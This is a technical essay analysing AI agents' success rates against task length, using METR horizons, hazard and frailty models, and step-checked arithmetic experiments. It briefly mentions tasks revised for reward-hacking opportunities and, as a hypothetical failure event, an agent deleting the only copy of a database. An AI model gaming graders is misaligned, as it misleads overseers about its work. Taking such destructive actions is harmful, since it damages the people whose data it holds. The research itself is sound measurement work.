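*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of about 0.2. METR's original figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), were 25 minutes for the 80% horizon and 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.18. For o3, they were 20 minutes and 1 hour 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. These ratios are all well below the 0.32 expected under constant risk, so success on METR's tasks declines more gradually with task length than it would under constant risk, whereas on Project Euler it mostly declined more steeply.

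Hamilton (2026) measured the departure from constant risk by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter $k$ was below 1 for every model, so the hazard along the curve falls as tasks get longer. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the human attempts. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but $k$ did not consistently rise or fall with model strength.

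Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because the exponential is a Weibull curve with $k = 1$, so the best Weibull curve always fits at least as well. However, the models attempted many of the same tasks, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found no clear winner. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for the other seven, while a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible description of failure, but accepts that the data do not settle the question. Both curves have a falling hazard, since METR's curve is log-logistic in task length and its hazard falls throughout when $s$ is below 1. This does not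 establish whether the risk also falls within a single task.

Errors in the estimated human times could also lower $k$. If the estimates stretch a true hundredfold range of task lengths into a 250-fold range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard would appear as a Weibull curve with $k = 0.83$. An error of this size could account for the values of $k$ nearest 1, but would not by itself produce a value of 0.6.

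Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. It had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which should mean an unusually low $k$, yet its fitted $k$ was close to that of other agents. Noise could explain this, because the two horizons would not be unusually far apart if the true 50% horizon was about three hours, near the bottom of METR's interval.

### Forecasts from three curves

To compare the forecasts, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves through that point are

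$$2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^s}.$$

The table uses $k = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$. Ord found that most models cluster around $k = 0.6$, and the slope for GPT-5 is close to 0.8.

| Curve | Success at 1 hour | Success at 40 hours | Success at 100 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 93% | 6% | 0.1% | 3 h 13 min | 9 min |
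| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 84% | 20% | 6% | 1 h 31 min | 31 s |
| Log-logistic, $s = 0.8$ | 86% | 25% | 14% | 1 h 46 min | 2 min |

The exponential predicts the highest success rate of the three for short tasks and the lowest for long ones. At 100 hours, it predicts a success rate of 0.1%, while the log-logistic predicts about 14%. The ratio between them keeps growing, because each doubling of task length squares the success rate under the exponential but eventually only multiplies it by about 0.57 under the log-logistic. A company that delegates 100-hour projects and can cheaply discard the failures might find a 14% success rate useful, but not 0.1%.

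A person with the same 10-hour horizon and the human $k$ of 0.37 would succeed on 74% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 100-hour tasks. People would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on short ones. This human curve also gives a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is too short for any real task and shows that these formulas are unreliable far from the data.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by only two percentage points at one hour, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost four. Ord gives a factor of 20, based on Hamilton's fits. The factor is very sensitive to the slope. With $k = 0.6$ and equal medians, raising the log-logistic slope from 0.8 to 1.1 produces Ord's figure.

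The choice of curve also changes how long it would take to gain an extra nine of reliability. Raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by 10 under the exponential, as in Ord's forecast, by 46 under the Weibull and by 18 under the log-logistic. If horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months, agents would take about 12, 20 and 15 months respectively to reach 99.9% success on tasks they now complete 99% of the time.

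METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, and Hamilton's finding that $k$ has changed little as models improved supports this. But the growth rate does not tell us the current length of the 99% horizon, and METR does not publish a figure for it. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design, and it is hard to time people on them.

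### How many tasks would separate the curves

Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent ones. An agent that fails one task in 10,000 would fail only once, on average, in a suite of 10,000 tasks. Running the same few tasks thousands of times would not be enough, because the results could reflect peculiarities of those tasks.

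Distinguishing the curves takes fewer tasks at lengths where their predicted success rates differ more. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference would need about 1,900 one-hour tasks to separate the Weibull and log-logistic curves in the table, which predict 84% and 86% success at that length. At 100 hours they predict 6% and 14%, so about 110 tasks would be enough. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that both curves are known exactly. Researchers would also have to estimate the median and the slope, which requires more tasks.

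Long tasks separate the curves most efficiently, but timing people on them takes many hours. One successful attempt at each of 110 tasks would take 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Four attempts each would take more than 20 years. If METR used estimated times instead, it could mistake errors in the estimates for a difference between the curves.

The exponential model, which assumes constant risk, predicts only 6% success at 40 hours, compared with 20% for the Weibull, so the same test would need about 30 tasks of that length to tell the two apart. Researchers would therefore need far less data to reject constant risk than to choose a model to replace it.

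### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All three curves assume that success declines smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing $\log_2 t$ in METR's formula with a flexible function $f(\log_2 t)$ that can never fall:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Each AI has its own ability $\alpha$, but all 26 share the same $\beta$ and $f$. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A second version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its human time and partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to.

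To check the models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both models scored better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a simpler logistic curve with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's original method on 11 of them. A shared slope implies the same ratio of 80% to 50% horizons for every agent, so the difference between GPT-5's and o3's ratios may be mostly noise.

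Because of the flat stretch, raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The largest corrections apply to models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The different methods give nearly the same curve for the strongest agents, so the flat stretch does not make current horizon estimates wrong.

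Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's plot follows their measure of ability, $\alpha$, almost exactly once they put the two on the same scale ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's horizons match $\alpha$ more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates. The plot can therefore track improvements in ability well even where its values in minutes are inaccurate.

The main risk for forecasts is another stretch where difficulty rises irregularly with task length, beyond the range of existing tasks. The tasks in the suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed last up to about 30 hours. If difficulty barely rose between 40 and 400 hours, a small improvement in agents could multiply the horizon by ten. If difficulty rose steeply there, the horizon could stall while agents kept improving. A curve fitted to shorter tasks cannot distinguish these cases.

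### Real work and tasks that fail at any length

METR's tasks are unusually tidy, so its horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's curve for the same models gave horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine and six hours.

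These extrapolations are not METR measurements. Naam's figures come from converting scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, which could account for some of the gap. Real requests may also include impossible tasks, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. Even a small minority of such requests can shorten an 80% horizon drastically.

Suppose a share $m$ of tasks fails whatever its length, while the rest have a constant hazard with half-life $H$. Success is then

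$$p(t) = (1-m)\,2^{-t/H}.$$

If 10% of tasks are impossible, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon falls from 0.32 to 0.20, which is METR's figure from 2025. If 15% are impossible, the ratio falls to 0.11. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon, because even the shortest tasks fail too often. A low ratio can therefore come from a few impossible tasks rather than from a hazard that changes with task length.

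Faulty tasks could have this effect in METR's suite. When METR revised its original 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or opportunities for reward hacking. Some of these faults would have made a task easier rather than impossible, so the share of impossible tasks was probably smaller than the share METR removed or changed. But if more than 1% of tasks are impossible, the agent has no 99% horizon, though any of the three curves in the table would still give a figure for it.

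## What success curves hide about risk within a task

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a success curve with a falling hazard even if the agent's risk never changes during a task. The falling hazard that Hamilton found in METR's success curves, which led Ord to withdraw the constant-risk hypothesis, may therefore not occur in any individual task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length have a constant hazard of 0.02 per human minute, and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.002. The success curve for all tasks together is

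$$S(t) = \tfrac12 e^{-0.02t} + \tfrac12 e^{-0.002t}.$$

| Human time (minutes) | 0 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on hard tasks | 100% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Success on easy tasks | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| Success on all tasks | 100% | 48% | 28% |
| Pooled hazard per minute | 0.011 | 0.0046 | 0.0021 |

The pooled hazard is the average of the two rates, weighted by how many successes each group contributes. Hard tasks contribute half of the successes at first, 14% at 100 minutes and under 1% at 300 minutes, so the average falls toward the lower rate, 0.002. The mixture has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.24, compared with 0.32 for identical tasks with constant risk and about 0.2 in METR's data.

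### Frailty

Demographers have long known about this effect. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen even if no individual's risk changes. If 80% of the prisoners have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have 0.01, the group's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01 as the high-risk members return to prison.

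The standard model comes from Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*. Each person has a fixed frailty $z$, which multiplies a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ that is the same for everyone. Frail people tend to die first, so the average frailty of the survivors, $\bar z(t)$, falls with age. The hazard of the whole population is

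$$\bar h(t) = \bar z(t)\,h_0(t),$$

which rises more slowly than any individual's hazard and can fall while individual hazards are constant or rising.

Vaupel and Missov (2014) show in *Unobserved population heterogeneity* that the pooled hazard changes at the average rate at which individual hazards change, minus the variance of the hazards among survivors. In the example with two kinds of task, each rate initially differs from the average by 0.009, so the variance starts at 0.000081. Even if the hazard within every task rose by 0.00005 per minute, the pooled hazard would at first fall by 0.000031 per minute.

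If frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\gamma$, and $H_0(t)$ is the cumulative baseline hazard, the survival function of the population is

$$S(t) = \bigl(1+\gamma H_0(t)\bigr)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

With a constant baseline hazard $\lambda$ and $\gamma = 1$, this becomes $1/(1+\lambda t)$. METR's log-logistic curve with a slope $s$ of 1 has the same form, so it could come from a set of tasks whose hazards are constant within each task but differ between tasks.

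The variance of frailty is hard to estimate from pooled data, but it affects the conclusions. In *Life Expectancy at Current Rates vs. Current Conditions*, Vaupel (2002) considers Swedish women in 1975, whose death rates implied a life expectancy of 78.15 years. Allowing for frailty lowers the life expectancy under that year's conditions to 77.52 years if the variance is 0.25, and to 76.36 years if it is 1. Differences between tasks can have a far larger effect on time horizons. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which letting tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

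### What a single curve can rule out

Zhao combines frailty with a Weibull hazard. An agent succeeds on a task with frailty $Z$ and human time $t$ with probability

$$p = e^{-Z(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $k$ describes the hazard within one task, while Hamilton's estimated $k$ describes a curve averaged over many tasks. In the model, $Z$ can have any distribution, as long as it is the same at every task length.

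Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope $s$ is compatible with every within-task shape $k$ at or above $s$, and with none below it. For example, a falling hazard ($k = 0.8$), a constant one ($k = 1$) and a rising one ($k = 2$) can all produce exactly the same curve with slope 0.8, so more data cannot distinguish them.

Very short tasks set the lower limit, $k \ge s$. A short task with frailty $Z$ fails with probability of about $Z(t/\lambda)^k$, so the average failure probability cannot shrink faster than $t^k$ as tasks get shorter. On the log-logistic curve it shrinks like $t^s$, which would be too fast if $k$ were below $s$.

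The same limit applies to Weibull curves. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the within-task shape is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of unequal difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models. Hamilton's fits are therefore not evidence that an agent's risk falls during a task.

A steep curve is more informative, because if $s$ is above 1, $k$ must be too, and the hazard within tasks must rise. The slope $s$ is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. On Project Euler the median ratio was 0.49, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.9. In Zhao's model, a typical language model's hazard would therefore rise within those problems.

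### Two runs of the same task

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate bad luck from task difficulty. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs on ten-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance on each task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is

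$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/\lambda)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/\lambda)^k}.$$

This is the chance that one run would succeed on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long with the same frailty. Averaging over tasks gives $S(2^{1/k}t)$, so the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted by $1/k$ on a $\log_2$ time axis. The table shows the result for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.8.

| Within-task shape $k$ | Hazard within a task | Both runs succeed at 10 hours | Length at which both succeed half the time |
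|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falling | 33% | 4.2 hours |
| 1 | constant | 36% | 5.0 hours |
| 2 | rising | 43% | 7.1 hours |

Runs of the same task agree more often when $k$ is high. A high $k$ means the hazard rises steeply, so an agent's chance of success on any one task drops sharply with length. The average curve can then fall gently only if tasks differ so widely in difficulty that the agent is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail on most of them.

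In a study that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which METR's agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If hazards were constant, this length would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, whatever the mix of task difficulties. On average it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6.

Testing the direction of the hazard does not require assuming a Weibull shape. If the average hazard does not rise during a task, doubling the length at most doubles the cumulative hazard, so the two-run curve must shift by at least 1. A shift reliably below 1 is therefore evidence of a rising hazard. However, a shift above 1 does not rule out a rise over part of the range.

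### METR's repeated runs

METR has published its individual runs on the older suite of 170 tasks and the newer one of 228. Zhao estimated the shift for 33 models on the older suite and 20 on the newer one, using several selections and weightings of tasks. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval entirely above 1. The runs therefore provide no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks, though they do not rule one out.

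There was evidence of a rising hazard for the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes). The table gives the number of models whose interval lay entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks included | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

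The comparison between batches matters because runs launched together may share a technical problem that makes their outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to the task. That agreement can look like a rising hazard. Only five of the ten leading models in the newer suite had enough runs in different batches for this comparison. In it, GPT-5's estimated shift was 0.30 on the older suite (interval 0.12 to 0.54) and 0.45 on the newer one.

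In the newer suite, the evidence disappears when the analysis includes only human-timed tasks. Across all eligible models, the median shift was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only human-timed tasks and 0.98 with only tasks whose times were estimated. Combining the two groups may therefore have lowered the estimate. The method assumes that the mix of difficulties does not change with task length, but most of METR's longest tasks have estimated times, while most of the shorter ones have measured times. Zhao mentions a changing mix of difficulties and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but cannot tell which is responsible.

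Random errors in the recorded times would increase the shift and could hide a rising hazard. A correction based on METR's estimates of those errors reduced the median shift for leading models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer suite. However, if true times scatter around an expert's estimate, rather than the estimate scattering around the true time, the original shift is unbiased and the correction makes it too small.

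Errors in human times also flatten the success curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting them would reduce leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and increase their 80% horizons by about 20%, though its estimates are also consistent with no change in either. Both changes together would raise a ratio of 80% to 50% horizon from 0.20 to 0.34, slightly above the 0.32 expected under constant risk. Timing errors could therefore produce the apparent fall in hazard even without differences in difficulty.

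For GPT-5 and o3, the older suite also gave slopes slightly above 1, which would imply a rising hazard even without repeated runs. But these slopes depend on the fitting method. Zhao's slope for GPT-5 is 1.11, while the horizons METR originally published imply about 0.8.

Zhao also describes *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper then under review. That paper estimates the distribution of frailty from METR's repeated runs without assuming a particular form, and also finds within-task shapes above 1. Both papers acknowledge that this conclusion depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with METR's data.

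### The prefix assumption

METR's data contain no outcomes from partway through a task, so using them to estimate the hazard within a task requires the prefix assumption. Under this assumption, the first hour of a four-hour task, for example, is exactly as hard as a one-hour task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 60% of twenty-step tasks. If the prefix assumption holds, 90% of the longer runs are still correct at step 10 and a third of those fail in the second half, so the hazard rises. But the longer tasks might be harder from the start, with a constant hazard of 2.5% per step compared with 1% in the short tasks. In that case, only 77% of the longer runs are still correct at step 10, and the hazard does not rise within any run. Both explanations predict the same final success rates.

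Zhao proves that this problem is general. If an agent's chance of completing a task falls as tasks get longer, one survival curve can pass through the results at every length, so a model that satisfies the prefix assumption fits perfectly, whatever happened during the runs. Any estimate based on final outcomes has the same problem, including the shift between the one-run and two-run curves.

End-of-task results can contradict the assumption only in special cases. In the clearest case, an agent succeeds more often on a longer task than on the first part of that task, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Mittal's small sample of runs.

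Zhao's results for METR's leading models could arise if the assumption is false. Suppose the hazard per minute is constant within each task but doubles whenever the task's length doubles. The cumulative hazard then quadruples, because the agent faces twice the hazard per minute for twice as many minutes. End-of-task data would give $k = 2$, even though the hazard never rises during a task. The leading models in the newer suite had a median $k$ of about 1.9.

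### The same steps in short and long tasks

To test the assumption, Zhao ran four experiments with tasks in which every step could be checked. Each task gives the model a starting number $x_0$ and two lists of coefficients, and asks it to calculate

$$x_j = a_j x_{j-1} + b_j$$

for every step. If $x_0 = 3$, $a_1 = 2$ and $b_1 = 1$, the first answer is 7. All answers are between 0 and 9. The 24-step version of a task is exactly the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps violates the prefix assumption.

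In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 tasks with reasoning turned on, eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. It did better on these steps in the shorter version for 65 tasks, worse for 17, and equally well for 18. If length had no effect, the model would be equally likely to do better on either version, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability below 0.0001.

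The effect appeared in the other three experiments too, each with 100 new tasks. The replication used two sampling settings.

| Experiment | Lengths | Steps compared | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | first 24 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same sampling as pilot | 24 and 48 | first 24 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended sampling | 24 and 48 | first 24 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
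| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | first 24 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | first 48 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

Zhao doubled the lengths for gpt-oss-20b because it made no errors in the first 24 steps during calibration. Zhao preregistered the experiments, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before the results came in, but did not use an external registry, so the dates come from the paper's own records.

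With the recommended sampling, most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors came just before step 24. In steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that were correct so far was 1.8% if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% if it continued to step 48. Self-conditioning on earlier errors is an unlikely cause, because these rates exclude runs with an earlier wrong answer. gpt-oss-20b's extra failures continued later into the task. Its failure rate in steps 25 to 30 was 1.6% in the shorter version and 7.2% in the longer one.

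### Longer lists or more work?

The longer version of a task has longer lists of coefficients in the prompt and requires the model to calculate more answers. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the models 48-step lists but asked for only the first 24 answers (96 and 48 for gpt-oss-20b). This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so Zhao also tested that sentence with the short lists. The table divides the loss of accuracy among these effects, in percentage points.

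| Change to the prompt | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lengthening the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Requesting all the answers, without the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists had the largest effect on both models, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input. Requesting more answers had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B in this experiment and a small one in the replication. For gpt-oss-20b, it accounted for about a third of the loss. Some of that may be due to runs with no usable answer (69 of 800 at the longest length). Counting all 69 as correct would still leave a total gap of at least 22.8 points.

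One possible reason is that a longer list makes it easier to pick the wrong coefficient. In the replication, 74 of Qwen3-8B's 100 first errors in steps 19 to 24 of the longer task matched a coefficient one or two positions away. But with only ten possible digits for each answer, many errors match a nearby coefficient by chance. The model also generated 42% more text with longer lists, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra text from the difficulty of finding the right coefficient.

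Other researchers have found similar losses when independent tasks share a prompt. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave language models many items at once, such as film reviews to classify, and found that the number of items affected accuracy more than the length of the text did. This makes it more plausible that doubling a list could matter even when it adds few tokens.

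In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when the prompt contained ten science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. The researchers attribute such losses to models reasoning less about each question. Across the open models and datasets they tested, reasoning per question typically shrank in proportion to $n^{-0.54}$ for $n$ questions, so each of ten questions received about 29% as much reasoning as it would alone. Accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning.

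Zhao checked whether this explanation fits the calculation task. When the steps were independent, so the model never needed its previous answer, it generated 54 tokens per step in the short version and 48 in the long one, and accuracy on the first 24 steps fell by 3.6 points. In the original task, where each answer depends on the last, tokens per step rose from 144 to 195, and accuracy also fell. Shorter reasoning may explain the drop in accuracy when the steps were independent, but there is no sign of it in the original task.

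### What this means for the estimated hazard

Scoring every step allows a direct test of whether the hazard rises within a run. If the average hazard does not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was 49.5 percentage points below that square, so risk accumulated faster in the second half on at least some of the tasks. The test uses only runs of the 48-step version, so it does not need the prefix assumption.

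End-of-task results exaggerated this rise. In the replication with the pilot's sampling setting, comparing the two task lengths gave a $k$ of 5.2, while comparing steps 24 and 48 within the same runs gave 3.6. The pilot had a similar gap. Comparing lengths overestimates $k$ because the longer task is harder throughout, and the comparison counts all of that extra difficulty as added risk in the later steps. If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the beginning, the $k$ estimates for its leading models are too high for the same reason.

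It is unknown whether long agent tasks are harder from the beginning. The experiments used two open models and one artificial calculation, with no tools or environment to act on. Effects can also vary between sets of tasks, since Qwen3-8B's failure rate in steps 19 to 24 of the shorter version was 1.8% in one experiment and 5.4% in another under the same conditions. A long software task might begin with a larger codebase and more instructions than a short one, which would resemble a longer list of coefficients. But it might also start with an easy setup stage that a short task lacks.

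Zhao also asked Qwen3-8B to do steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate per six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the 24-step version of a task. The improvement could come from the shorter lists or from removing the model's earlier reasoning. Outside an experiment, somebody would have to verify the intermediate value before restarting from it.

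To test the prefix assumption on real agent tasks, researchers would need versions of different lengths with the same opening, and would need to check whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. The same task does not have to appear at both lengths. Zhao repeatedly split 100 of the calculation tasks into halves and used one length for each. The difference was still statistically significant in every split of the replication data and in 76% of the splits from the experiment on causes.

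## Sudden collapse

In Zhao's experiments, a longer list of coefficients raised Qwen3-8B's risk of error on the same 24 calculations, but most runs still got them right. A heavier load might leave an agent with no state in which it can keep working. A diffusion model does not produce this sudden change, because the state moves in small steps and survival changes smoothly with the drift, the noise and the distance to the boundary. Sudden failure is possible in a jump process, where a single event carries the run across the boundary, and in a threshold model, where a small increase in load removes the stable region around correct behaviour.

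### Jumps

An agent could delete the only copy of a database at step 3 or at step 300, however well the run was going. Suppose such events happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, independently of everything else, and let $S_0(t)$ and $h_0(t)$ be the survival function and hazard from diffusion alone. Then

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,S_0(t), \qquad h(t) = \lambda + h_0(t).$$

In the random walk that starts 10 units from the boundary, a jump rate of 0.5% per step lowers survival from 0.996 to 0.95 at 10 steps and from 0.33 to 0.20 at 100 steps. Jumps cause nearly all the failures in the first 10 steps. If the agent corrects small errors well, $S_0$ stays close to 1 and the model reduces to a constant risk of failure per step.

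A jump that is fatal from any distance gives no warning, because one step before it the deviation score looks the same as in runs that survive. For smaller jumps, the score has some predictive value. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, a jump from distance $x$ from the boundary crosses it with probability $e^{-x/m}$, so runs close to the boundary fail more often.

### Thresholds

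Unlike Carson's severity equation, this one has a real threshold:

$$dD = (\ell - D + D^2)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $\ell$ is a push that grows with load, $-D$ is correction, and $D^2$ is the tendency of large errors to cause more errors. The drift is zero at

$$D = \frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4\ell}}{2}.$$

The lower value is stable and the upper one is a tipping point. They are 0.2 and 0.8 at $\ell = 0.16$, 0.4 and 0.6 at $\ell = 0.24$, and they meet at $\ell = 0.25$. Above that load, the drift is always positive. At $\ell = 0.26$, the drift carries a run from 0 to a boundary at 1 in about 27 time units, even without noise.

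Noise makes the threshold less sharp, because the agent can fail while the stable point still exists. With $\sigma = 0.1$, Kramers' formula gives a mean escape time of about 14,000 time units at $\ell = 0.16$ and roughly 280 at $\ell = 0.20$. The chance of failure in a run of 100 units therefore rises from under 1% to about 30% between these two values of $\ell$.

In principle, there is a warning sign before the collapse. Near the stable point, the agent corrects disturbances at the rate $\sqrt{1-4\ell}$, which falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as the load rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Disturbances then take three times as long to fade, and the variance of the score triples. A researcher needs many logged steps at a nearly steady load to detect these changes.

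| Model | Failures over time | Effect of more load | Sign before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion toward a boundary | few at first, then a peak | gradual | deviation grows |
| Fatal jumps | constant hazard from the first step | depends on how load changes the jump rate | none |
| Threshold | rare below it, nearly simultaneous above it | sharp drop in success | disturbances fade more slowly |

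### When the agent's picture of the world fails

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) looked for a threshold in three simulated environments. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. In GraphNav, it finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier calls. The simulator records the true state after every action, and the agent keeps a written estimate of that state, so software can compare the two at each step.

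The experiments varied two kinds of load. State size, set to 5, 10, 20 or 40, is the number of things the agent has to track. State dependency, set to 1, 2, 4 or 6, is the number of conditions that connect an action to the current state. Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of at most 40 steps.

In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at size 5 and in none at size 20 or above. At size 10, its success fell as dependency rose. The whole transition therefore happened within a fourfold increase in size. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, the critical size was about 14. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected success, and in ToolDAG, dependency reduced success even at size 5.

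The same scan gave critical sizes of 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. These figures do not support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later, because GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, had the highest critical size of the four models.

Song and Cai also compared two first passage times within each failed run. The first is the step at which the agent's estimate, averaged over a short window, agrees with less than half of the true state. The second is the step of the first invalid action, one the true state does not allow. Among failed runs near the transition that had both events, the estimate failed first in 71% to 78%, both events occurred at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The estimate failure's median lead was two steps for both models in all three environments.

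The design partly determines this order, because the agent chooses actions based on its estimate, and an accurate estimate would rule out most invalid ones. The length of the lead is more informative. Two steps is a short warning in a 40-step run, and outside a simulator there is usually no record of the true state to compare the estimate with.

For Claude Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps. These averages could come from a gradual decline in each run or from sudden drops at different times. For example, if agreement in each run fell from 90% to 35% in a single step, the averages would match if 11%, 40%, 71% and 93% of runs had dropped by those four steps. Plots of individual runs would distinguish the two cases. Either way, a fall this fast does not fit a slow random walk across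 the whole run.

### A steep curve without a threshold

Compounding could produce the same curve. Suppose the risk per step rises with state size $s$ as $s^q$, and half of all 40-step runs succeed at size 14. Success is then approximately

$$p(s) = 2^{-(s/14)^q}.$$

| Growth of risk with size | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 20 | Size 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 1$ | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| $q = 3$ | 97% | 78% | 13% | 0% |
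| $q = 5$ | 99.6% | 88% | 2% | 0% |

With $q = 5$, it would be unsurprising to see 100 successes out of 100 at size 5 and none out of 100 at size 20. The risk per step would be 0.01% at size 5, 1.7% at size 14 and 10% at size 20. The risk rises steeply, but there is no load at which a stable region disappears. Risk proportional to size ($q = 1$) does not fit. If larger puzzles also need more moves, the extra steps account for part of the steepness.

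Song and Cai count a drop in success of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings as a "cliff". A smooth curve can meet this test because the sizes on the main grid double each time. With $q = 3$, success falls by 65 points between sizes 10 and 20. The choice of environment also favoured steep curves. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle as the main environment because it was the only candidate in which both pilot models showed a steady decline with dependency and a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels, equivalent to two of the ten pilot runs at each level.

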